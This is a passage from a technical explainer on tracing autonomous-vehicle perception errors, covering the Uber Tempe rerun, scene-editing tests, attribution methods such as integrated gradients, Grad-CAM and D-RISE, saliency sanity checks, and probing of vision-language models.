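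Wan and colleagues also assume that each crash has one faulty component. They argue that if a given bug appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs will almost never coincide. But faults in an ADS are often not independent, since an unusual object can cause errors in the detector and the path predictor at once. In Tempe, either correct labels or a path predictor that could handle changing labels might have prevented the crash. If either change alone would have been enough, the method would identify only perception as the fault, because it tests perception first. An engineer could avoid this by testing all the components and listing every replacement that prevents the crash.

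Replacing a whole component also corrects more than the suspected error. Perfect perception corrects the object's position and speed as well as its label, so testing a label error requires the narrower replacement from the scooter example. Before engineers try any replacement, the simulated crash has to involve the same mistake as the real one. A computer model of a scooter may look different enough from a real scooter that the detector labels it correctly, leaving engineers no error to trace.

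### Uber's rerun of the Tempe data

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked Uber how its later software changes would have affected the outcome. Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that the new software would have correctly classified the woman from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software would also have predicted that she would cross the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

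The timing is plausible, because ordinary braking could still have stopped the car with 4 seconds left. Uber reported when the car would have begun braking, but not where it would have stopped. The recording could no longer represent the drive once braking began, because the car would have been slowing down.

The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer delayed emergency braking by one second, and let the braking force build up four times as fast as the old one did. Uber had also changed how the system combined sensor data, and the NTSB's account mentions "other changes" without listing them.

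Some of these changes probably made no difference in the rerun. The planned braking was gentle enough that the software would not have treated it as an emergency, so the old one-second delay should not have applied. Keeping the earlier positions could have improved the predicted path, but it does not explain why the label became "pedestrian". The new label must have come from the new way of combining sensor data, one of the unlisted changes, or both. If Uber had retrained the classifier on this recording or similar ones, a correct label would be much less impressive, but the NTSB does not say whether it had.

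Two more reruns would have helped to separate the causes. One would use the old classifier but keep the object's earlier positions when its label changed, and the other would use the new classifier but discard those positions. Keeping the positions might not have been enough on its own, because the original software predicted the wrong path even during the one-second period when the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software discarded no history.

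The NTSB also doesn't mention any rerun of the *original* software to check that it reproduced the recorded labels. Without that check, outsiders can't rule out that part of the improvement came from the rerun itself, for example because a laboratory computer processed every frame on time. Uber, which ran the test and reported the result, also had an interest in showing that the problem was solved. The rerun is reasonable evidence that the new system would have responded differently to the same data, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

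### Changing the scene instead of the software

Engineers can also keep the software fixed and change what the sensors recorded. *ROCAS* (2024) changes both the scene and the software's settings to find the object that triggered a crash and the setting that allowed it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) changes only the scene, removing one object at a time from a CARLA simulation and rerunning the drive. The change in the car's behaviour measures how much that object mattered.

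For a misclassification, the edits have to be finer. An engineer investigating the scooter might turn it by 30 degrees, brighten the scene, replace the street behind it or remove its seat, changing one thing at a time. The logits are a more sensitive measure than the label. Suppose the logit for "vehicle" is 2 points higher than the logit for "pedestrian" in the original image, but only 0.3 higher after the engineer removes the seat. The label is still wrong, but the seat evidently accounts for much of the error. If turning the scooter only reduces the difference to 1.9, that angle probably matters little. If the system combines camera and lidar data, the engineer must edit the lidar points to match the image, or they will still include the seat.

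Each kind of image edit has its own difficulty. Darkening an image is easy, but a real night scene also has headlight glare and more camera noise. Rotating an object reveals sides that the camera never recorded, so the engineer needs a three-dimensional model of it. Removing a part leaves a hole, and whatever fills it is also new input to the perception system.

Zarei and colleagues generated their new backgrounds to find rare failures before they happen on the road. They then altered some of the images that had made the detector fail. In the examples they show, the detector still failed after they changed a white car to red or blue, or changed the season to winter. This suggests that the failures did not depend on the car's colour.

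The generator can introduce unintended flaws. Some of the images contained uneven road markings, unnatural text or nonsensical objects. If a detector fails on a foggy image that contains a garbled sign, either the fog or the sign could have caused the failure. The researchers examined 24 mislabelled car images and estimated that in two of them the detector's focus had shifted to an unnatural object.

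To check realism, researchers measured how closely the generated images resembled the original photograph. They found no significant difference between the images that caused failures and the images that didn't, which makes it less likely that only the least realistic images caused failures. But both groups came from the same generator and could share the same flaws, so the comparison can't replace a test on real photographs.

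As a control, an engineer could use the generator to recreate the original surroundings, a clear day on the same kind of road. If the detector also fails on that image, the generator's flaws are a more likely cause than the weather.

Zarei and colleagues noticed that the detector often labelled a car a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof, and they suspected that this strip of road caused the error. An engineer could easily test this by covering the strip with a hedge, then putting an identical hedge elsewhere in the image as a control. If only the first edit restores the label "car", the strip of road probably contributed to the error. The researchers left tests of suspected causes to future work.

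## Which parts of the input produced the label?

An engineer can test whether a scooter's seat or a strip of road caused a wrong label by editing the recording, but first needs a reason to suspect that part of the input. An attribution map can help by assigning credit for one of the network's outputs to parts of the input, such as pixels or lidar points. Engineers usually display the map as a heatmap over the image. The main methods for computing it use gradients, feature maps, relevance propagation or masking. They can produce different maps for the same image because they measure different things.

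### Choosing the output to explain

An attribution map explains a single number, so the engineer has to choose that number first. In an earlier example, a network labelled a mobility scooter a bicycle. The wheels added 3 to both the bicycle logit and the vehicle logit. The handlebars added 3 to the bicycle logit and subtracted 2 from the vehicle logit, and neither part affected the pedestrian logit. The credit for each part depends on the question:

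| Question | Number to explain | Wheels | Handlebars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why bicycle? | Bicycle logit | 3 | 3 |
| Why bicycle rather than pedestrian? | Bicycle logit minus pedestrian logit | 3 | 3 |
| Why bicycle rather than vehicle? | Bicycle logit minus vehicle logit | 0 | 5 |

The wheels are evidence for "bicycle", but they don't explain why the network preferred it to "vehicle", because they raised both logits equally.

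For computing a gradient map, a category's logit is usually a better choice than its softmax confidence. A small change in the logit changes the confidence $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.22 at a confidence of 0.67 but only 0.007 at 0.993, so a gradient map of the confidence can be faintest for the most confident errors.

### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen output changes when one input changes slightly. For a logit $y$ and a pixel value $x_i$, it is $\partial y / \partial x_i$. Software can compute the gradients for all the pixels in one pass from the output back to the image. The resulting map shows only which pixels would change the logit most if they became slightly brighter or darker.

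The pixels with the largest gradients may not be the ones that made the logit high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution assigns nothing to $x$, even though it is the only input. A network's response to a wheel could level off in the same way once the wheel is clearly visible.

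Gradient maps of images also tend to be noisy. A method called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by making slight random changes to many copies of the image and averaging their maps.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients avoid the levelling-off problem by adding up gradients along a path instead of measuring them at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the real input $x$:

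$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the software computes gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path and averages the gradients.

Take a small network with two inputs, $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and the input (1, 1), where $f = 1$.

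- From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together. For the first half of the path $f$ stays at zero and both gradients are 0. For the second half both gradients are 1. The average is 0.5, so each input gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- From the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ does not change, so it gets 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 along the whole path, so $x_2$ gets 1.

Each pair of attributions adds up to 1, the change in $f$ between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness. Both answers are correct, because one describes the effect of adding both inputs and the other describes the effect of adding $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already there. The statement "$x_1$ contributed nothing" is meaningless without the baseline.

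With a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets zero attribution because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. A scooter's black tyres could get zero attribution for the label "bicycle" even if the network relied on them. An engineer could instead use the same street without the scooter as the baseline. The map would then divide the change in the logit caused by the scooter among the pixels, but the images along the path would contain a half-transparent scooter, which the network was not trained on.

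Completeness alone doesn't determine how credit is divided. SHAP, another widely used method, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from the baseline. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

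### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM assigns credit to positions in a feature map instead of to pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, where the features describe parts of objects but still have a position in the image. It has two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

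$A^k$ is the activation map of feature $k$, $Z$ is the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ is the logit of category $c$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of feature $k$ on that logit. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero.

Suppose a network has two features, one for wheels and one for an upright body. Their activations are 2 and 0 at the scooter's wheel, and 0 and 3 at the rider. The weights for "bicycle" are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives 3 at the wheel and −1.5 at the rider. The map shows negative values as 0, so an engineer can't tell whether the rider had no effect or counted against "bicycle". The weights for "pedestrian" are −0.5 and 1, so that map shows 0 at the wheel and 3 at the rider.

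To find out why the system chose "bicycle" rather than "pedestrian", the engineer should subtract the pedestrian logit from the bicycle logit before computing the map. The weights are then 2 and −1.5, and the map shows 4 at the wheel. Subtracting the two finished maps would give only 3, because Grad-CAM has already discarded the negative values. Integrated gradients keep negative values, so subtracting before or after gives the same result.

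Grad-CAM is fast, but its maps are coarse. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was only 14 by 14 cells, so a scooter half as wide as the picture would cover seven columns. That resolution is enough to separate the rider from the road behind, but perhaps not the handlebars from the seat.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the chosen output and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, unit $i$ receives

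$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the credit that unit $j$ has already received. If unit $j$ has a credit of 3 and two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to it, they get 2 and 1. If they contributed 4 and −3, which sum to 1, they get 12 and −9. Most versions therefore adjust the rule to prevent small sums from producing huge credits.

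The method breaks a logit down layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the resulting map can depend on details of the network that don't affect its output, so two networks that give the same result for every possible image could get different maps. This is a serious problem if the map is supposed to describe how the output depends on the image. It matters less to an investigator who wants to know how one particular network reached its result, because two networks can compute the same thing in different ways.

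### Covering parts of the image

An engineer can also cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes. This needs no access to the network's weights or activations, only the ability to run it. The simplest version slides a grey square across the image and records the score at each position. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed for classifiers, covers many random regions at once. The importance of a pixel is the average score over all the masked images in which it stayed visible:

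$$\text{importance}(i) = \frac{\sum_m M_m(i)\, f(x \odot M_m)}{\sum_m M_m(i)}$$

$M_m(i)$ is 1 if mask $m$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 if the mask covers it, and $f(x \odot M_m)$ is the score for the masked image. The actual masks have soft edges, which makes the map smoother, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors.

Suppose the network scores "bicycle" at 0.9 when the scooter's wheels and seat are both visible, 0.8 with only the wheels, 0.2 with only the seat and 0.1 with neither. The wheels get an importance of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the seat gets (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The seat hardly matters, because its 0.55 is only slightly above the average of 0.5 over all four images. The differences between regions are therefore more informative than the values.

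### Boxes, labels and missed objects

Methods for explaining classifiers need a single score to explain, but a detector can produce hundreds of boxes, and covering part of the image may move a box as well as change its label. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the scores of masked images) mainly explain a box's label and can't explain its position.

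Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to detectors under the name D-RISE. The engineer first specifies a target, which is a box with a label. After each random mask, the software compares the target $t$ with every box $j$ that the detector now proposes, and uses the best match as the score:

$$s(t, j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

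The first factor is the overlap between the boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$. The second is the similarity between their category scores, $P_t$ and $P_j$. The third, $O_j$, is the detector's confidence that box $j$ contains an object of any kind, and is omitted for detectors that don't report one. If the factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.36. If a different mask shifts the box and reduces the overlap to 0.4, the score falls to 0.18, even though the label has not changed.

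The choice of target depends on the error:

- For a wrong label, the engineer makes one map for the scooter's box with "bicycle" and another for the same box with the correct label, then subtracts them. In one of the paper's examples, a detector had labelled a television a microwave, and the difference between the maps was largest in the surroundings.
- For a badly placed box, the engineer keeps the label and compares the detector's box with the correct one. A box around an umbrella was too large, and the map pointed to the umbrella's handle.
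- For a missed object, a person draws the box and supplies the label. A gradient method has no detection to start from here, but D-RISE can use any target.

The last option can help engineers find where a detection was lost. In one picture, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the network had useful features and the detection failed later, for example when the software removed overlapping boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features. An engineer should check the scores as well as the colours, because software that stretches the colour scale to fit each map will always show a bright spot somewhere.

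With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another. That is far too slow to run in a moving vehicle but fast enough for an investigation.

### Lidar points

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to lidar. The researchers divided the space around the vehicle into 20-centimetre cubes and randomly removed all the points in some of them. They turned and shifted the grid before each run, so that different points were grouped together each time and every point got its own value. After 3,000 runs, each point's importance was the average score over the runs in which it was present.

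A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away, so removing the same share of cubes might hardly affect the near car but make the far one undetectable. The method therefore keeps a larger share of distant cubes. It scores a detection by its label, confidence, position, size and heading, and can also produce a map for one of these properties alone.

The maps suggested causes for two false detections. One detector labelled a dumpster as a car, and the points that mattered most were along the dumpster's top rear edge, which resembled a roof rail. It also labelled a trailer as a car, apparently because of the licence plate. Both objects had a part that is common on cars, just as a mobility scooter can have wheels like a bicycle's. For pedestrians, the head and shoulders mattered most in every detector tested.

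Some detections came from boxes that contained no lidar points. The maps showed that the detector was responding to gaps shaped like a car's shadow in the points on the ground. An investigator who examined only the inside of the box would have found nothing to explain the label.

When a system combines sensors, covering an object in only one sensor's data may hide a cause of the label. If either the camera image or the lidar points would be enough for the label "bicycle", removing the scooter from one at a time leaves the label unchanged, and both inputs appear unimportant. The same can happen with two cameras whose views overlap. Engineers need to cover the object in each sensor's data separately and then in all of the sensors' data together.

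### Deletion tests and unnatural inputs

Researchers often check a map by deleting the parts of the image it ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the detection should disappear faster than with random deletion. An insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image and measures how soon the detection returns. The table shows results for YOLOv3, a common camera detector, on everyday photographs. The pointing score is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the object's box.

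| Method | Pointing | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE has the best result in every column, but the plain gradient is nearly as good in the deletion test. The comparison also favours D-RISE, because Petsiuk and colleagues graded the deletions and insertions with the same similarity formula that D-RISE uses to build its maps. The other two methods explained only the category score. The pointing score doesn't measure faithfulness. If a detector uses the road to label a car, a faithful map should highlight the road, but the pointing test would count that as a mistake.

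In the lidar tests, removing the most important points first degraded detections faster than removing points at random, and removing the least important first degraded them more slowly. Schinagl and colleagues removed only points inside detected boxes to keep the comparison fair, since random points far away would matter less.

Deleting part of an input can itself make the input out-of-distribution. Few training images contain a scooter with a grey square over its handlebars. If the bicycle logit falls from 6 to 1, the handlebars may have been important, or the network may be responding unpredictably to the grey square. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test of this kind that would distinguish the effects of an unnatural image, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method, so they chose a method by its mathematical properties instead. A network's response to an altered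 image is especially hard to interpret when the object was already unfamiliar.

Covering part of an image can lower the logit because of the cover itself, not just what it hides. Engineers can reduce this problem by covering the same part in several ways, such as with blur, grey and a patch of road. If the logit falls by a similar amount each time, the cover is less likely to be the cause. They can also cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the image and compare the results. Random masks need these checks too, since D-RISE covers about half of each image.

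Removing lidar points seems more natural, and Schinagl and colleagues argue that real objects often block groups of neighbouring points. But a real obstacle also reflects the laser and adds points, whereas the method only removes them. Removing points could also create evidence for a car if gaps in the ground points can lead a detector to report one, as may have happened with the detections in empty boxes.

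### Planted causes

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a known cue to the training images. Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot to a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in a set of images, then trained a detector on them. On images without dots, its average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, so it had evidently learned to use the dots.

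When the dot appeared on an empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In another image, where the dot had been moved away from a real hydrant, the detector labelled the hydrant a bottle. The paper's main text attributes this error to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top, while a caption attributes it to the dot. Both explanations refer to the same map, so a heatmap still needs interpretation even when researchers plant the cause.

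A dot is also an easy cause to find because it is small and stays in one place. The test is less informative about causes spread across the whole image, such as fog or a lorry's unusual pose.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A convincing heatmap may not depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map describes what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, so their maps should also have differed from those of properly trained networks.

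Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps look crisp because they mostly trace the edges in the picture, which an edge detector can do without any training. Selvaraju and colleagues had also found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a picture that contained both, so the maps could not explain why a network chose "cat" rather than "dog".

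After several blocks of layers were randomised, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values had changed so much that their ranking no longer matched the original. The outline can remain because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries the bird's shape into the map. An investigator who judged such a map by eye could therefore accept it as an explanation even if the network had learned nothing.

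*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those it produced for a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises layers starting from the output.

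Randomising a model's weights remains a common check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it for a new type of image classifier. D-RISE passed, because its maps became unintelligible when the weights were randomised. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would also change when the weights did.

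### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for many methods, using a map to predict the effect of changing part of the scene can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive value on the scooter's seat does not reliably show that a brighter seat would raise the vehicle logit.

For example, let $x$ be the brightness of the seat, with 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the recorded image, and suppose nothing else affects the vehicle logit. In network A, the logit equals $x$. In network B, the logit rises steadily to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in $x$, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and continuing to fall beyond that. Both logits go from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the recorded image, so any method with the completeness property must give the seat a value of 1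 in both networks. But a slightly brighter seat would raise the logit in A and lower it in B.

The theorem generalises this. For any two ways in which the output could respond near the recorded image, there are networks that respond in those two ways but have the same attribution. No rule based only on the attribution can therefore reliably tell them apart. The result has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet this condition.
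- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the engineer is asking about, as a black image usually does.
- The set of possible networks is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

The theorem covers the whole set of possible networks, but an investigator has one trained network, which might behave more simply. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tables of data and three collections of small images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to guessing on images. The image tests covered single pixels, but an engineer is more likely to ask about a whole seat or wheel. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the image tests don't show how badly the methods do on them.

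Narrower questions can be answered more reliably. Plain gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes to the input, and all these methods are correct for a linear model. For larger changes, the researchers recommend making the change and running the network again, as engineers do when they edit a recording. In their example, if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten pixels. They produce no false alarms and find over 90% of real effects. At 10 milliseconds per run, this would take a little over three minutes, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

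A related proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features that occur together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If wheels and handlebars nearly always appear together in the training images, one network may rely on the wheels and an equally accurate one on the handlebars, so the same ranking can't be faithful to both. An investigator with the original weights is less affected, because only one network was driving the car, but a map of a retrained version may highlight a different part simply because the new network relies on a different feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem. For the scooter, that would mean giving one value to the wheels and handlebars together.

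### The right object but an unknown property

A heatmap may be just as bright on the scooter when the label is wrong as when it is right. It shows a location but not what the network used there. If the heatmap is bright over the seat, the network could have responded to the seat's shape, its colour, its glossy surface or the way it joins the wheels. The location is also less precise than it looks in a Grad-CAM map, because each position in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. A bright cell over the seat may partly come from the road behind it.

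The lidar maps have the same limitation. Licence plates were very important to one detector, and Schinagl and colleagues attributed this to how strongly plates reflect the laser. The map alone could not establish that, since a plate also has a distinctive position and a flat shape. Their best evidence came from retraining the detector without reflectivity values, after which it relied more on the edges of cars. This evidence is still indirect, because the retrained detector is a different network.

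Written summaries can make a heatmap seem more informative than it is. Zarei and colleagues gave Grad-CAM heatmaps to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked what might have misled the detector. They withheld the detector's output so that the answer would depend on the heatmap. In one image, the detector had labelled a car a truck and reported an aeroplane that was not there. GPT-4o's caption suggested that attention to the background and road might have made the detector miss the object and report a false one. The caption was right about the false object, but the detector had mislabelled the car, not missed it, and the caption did not mention the wrong label.

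To find the property, an engineer has to go back to editing the recording, for example by changing only the colour of the scooter's seat and then only its shape.

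## What do the network's internal activations reveal?

Editing a recording can show that the shape of a scooter's seat affected the label, but not what happened in the network between the image and the label. The network may have computed features of a person and lost them in a later layer, or it may have kept them to the end and given them too little weight. Engineers examine the activations to tell these faults apart, recomputing them from the recorded input and the original weights. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image models other than the detectors in vehicles.

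### Following an object through the layers

Suppose a detector labelled a person pushing a bicycle "bicycle", and engineers want to know why the label was not "pedestrian". They collect pedestrians and bicycles that the detector labelled correctly, at a similar distance and in similar light. At each layer they average the features of each group and measure how far the failed object lies from the two averages. The results might look like this:

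| Layer | Distance to pedestrians | Distance to bicycles | Familiar objects closest to their own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 81% |
| 15 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 93% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 98% |

The object's activations are closer to the pedestrians at layer 10 and closer to the bicycles at layer 15, so they moved towards the wrong category between those layers. Distances are comparable only within a row, because each layer has its own scale. As a check on the method, the last column shows how often ordinary pedestrians and bicycles are closer to their own group. At layer 5 this happens only 54% of the time, so the near tie in that row is uninformative.

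If most of the reference bicycles come from night scenes and most of the reference pedestrians from daytime scenes, any object at night will look like a bicycle in the comparison. A box that contains both a person and a bicycle mixes their features, so it helps to repeat the comparison using only the part of the feature map that covers the person.

The logit lens is a quicker method that needs no reference examples. It applies the network's last layer, which turns features into logits, to the activations of an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists it among the techniques that let engineers observe activations without changing the network. The method assumes the earlier layer arranges its features in much the same way as the last one. That is often roughly true of transformers, but many detectors have layers of different sizes, so the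 last layer cannot accept the earlier activations.

### Probes

A distance combines all the features into one number. A probe tests for a single property, such as "person present" or "wheels present". It is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that engineers train on the activations $h$ of one layer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for scenes with the property and close to 0 for scenes without it. The driving network does not change.

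An engineer can follow each property separately by putting a probe at every layer. If the "person present" probe gives the failed object 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.30 at layer 20, the later layers have either discarded the evidence of a person or rearranged it so that a linear probe no longer finds it. If the probe still gives 0.95 at the last layer, the network mislabeled the object even though the information was available.

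A probe's accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the scenes contain a person, a probe that always outputs "yes" is right 90% of the time. A probe can also learn to detect something that often appears with people, such as a crosswalk, instead of the people themselves. The best protection is to use images that differ only in the property being tested.

### Five vision-language models and simple traffic scenes

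Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made such images in the CARLA simulator for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. One pair might show the same street in the same weather, with and without a pedestrian. Other sets varied the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels, the side of the road a pedestrian was on, which of a truck's indicators was lit, and the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was moving. The objects were 5 to 50 metres from the camera.

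The researchers tested five models with fewer than four billion parameters, because the computers in vehicles can't run much larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general models, VST has extra training in spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA has extra training in driving. The researchers tested VST before and after reinforcement learning (VST-SFT and VST-RL). In each model, a vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. The researchers trained probes on the layers of all three parts and, for most questions, tested them on a simulated town that wasn't in their training data.

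The table gives results at 5 metres. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, and the second is the accuracy of a probe on the last layer. Guessing would score 20% on the count and 50% on the other questions.

| Model | Is there a pedestrian? | How many pedestrians? | Which indicator is on? | Bicycle's direction | Pedestrian's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
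| Ovis2.5 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 86.5 / 88.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 49.0 / 84.0 | 50.0 / 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 87.0 / 94.8 | 75.8 / 84.6 | 50.0 / 99.9 | 50.0 / 79.0 | 53.0 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.0 / 95.7 | 78.3 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 40.0 / 75.0 | 45.0 / 60.5 |
| VST-SFT | 92.0 / 99.7 | 82.5 / 87.8 | 58.0 / 98.1 | 49.0 / 85.5 | 50.0 / 62.6 |
| VST-RL | 91.0 / 99.9 | 81.5 / 88.0 | 81.0 / 99.7 | 38.0 / 87.0 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
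| DriveFusionQA | 100.0 / 100.0 | 83.4 / 82.2 | 50.0 / 89.2 | 50.0 / 79.4 | 50.0 / 66.6 |

Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the information is not linearly available at the last layer, so the probe and the model both do badly. The pedestrian's direction is the clearest case. In a cognitive failure, the probe can detect the information but the model still answers wrongly. InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing about the truck's indicator, although a probe on the same activations was right 99.9% of the time.

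The result for the bicycle's direction falls in between, since the probes scored 75% to 87% while the models' answers were no better than guessing. Each two-choice question had only 100 test images per distance, so differences of a few points mean little.

The qualification "linearly available" is important in the early layers because a linear probe can miss information that later layers could still extract. It matters less at the last layer, where the model computes its output with a linear formula, so information in any other form can no longer affect the output. The same is true of a detector that computes its logits linearly from its last features.

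#### Where the information was lost

From the middle or late layers of the vision encoder onwards, probes detected a pedestrian 5 to 20 metres away almost perfectly, but they did worse at 30 to 50 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres away was 49 pixels wide and 92 high in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The probes' performance partly recovered in the language model, perhaps because it received the question, unlike the vision encoder.

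For the truck's indicator, by contrast, probes on the vision encoder did little better than guessing when the researchers averaged the features over the whole image. At short distances, accuracy then rose steeply within one or two middle layers of the language model. Averaging had removed the features' positions, which are needed to tell left from right. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, some of the information was already detectable in the vision encoder. An engineer who compresses activations before training a probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the network lost information that the compression removed.

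#### Possible causes of the wrong answers

Some of the cognitive failures may occur because a language model divides its probability among many similar tokens, so variants such as "tw" can take probability from the correct answer, "Two". A small classifier trained on the models' output scores closed most of the gap in some cases by using such variants, but in others the scores contained nothing it could use. The wording of the question also mattered, since Ovis2.5 identified the indicator every time when the prompt listed the possible answers, but only half the time when it didn't. Neither explanation applies to an ordinary detector, which has a single logit for each category and no prompt.

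Because the simulated images are simpler than real streets, the researchers also tested the probes on nuScenes photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away. The probes for presence were right in 81.5% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the model, and the probes for count in 61.5% to 90.4%. The researchers did not run this test for the indicator or for direction of travel.

### Concept directions and labelled units

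The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the probe's output rise. TCAV, which stands for "testing with concept activation vectors", uses such a direction to estimate whether a concept affects a category. Engineers train a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept, such as glossy metal, from random images. They then take its direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and calculate

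$$S = \nabla_h\, y \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla_h\, y$ is the gradient of the category's logit $y$ with respect to the activations. If the gradient of the vehicle logit is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "glossy metal" would raise the vehicle logit. The TCAV score is the share of a category's images for which $S$ is positive. For a single misclassified scooter, an engineer would use the value of $S$ itself, which, like any gradient, describes only the effect of small changes.

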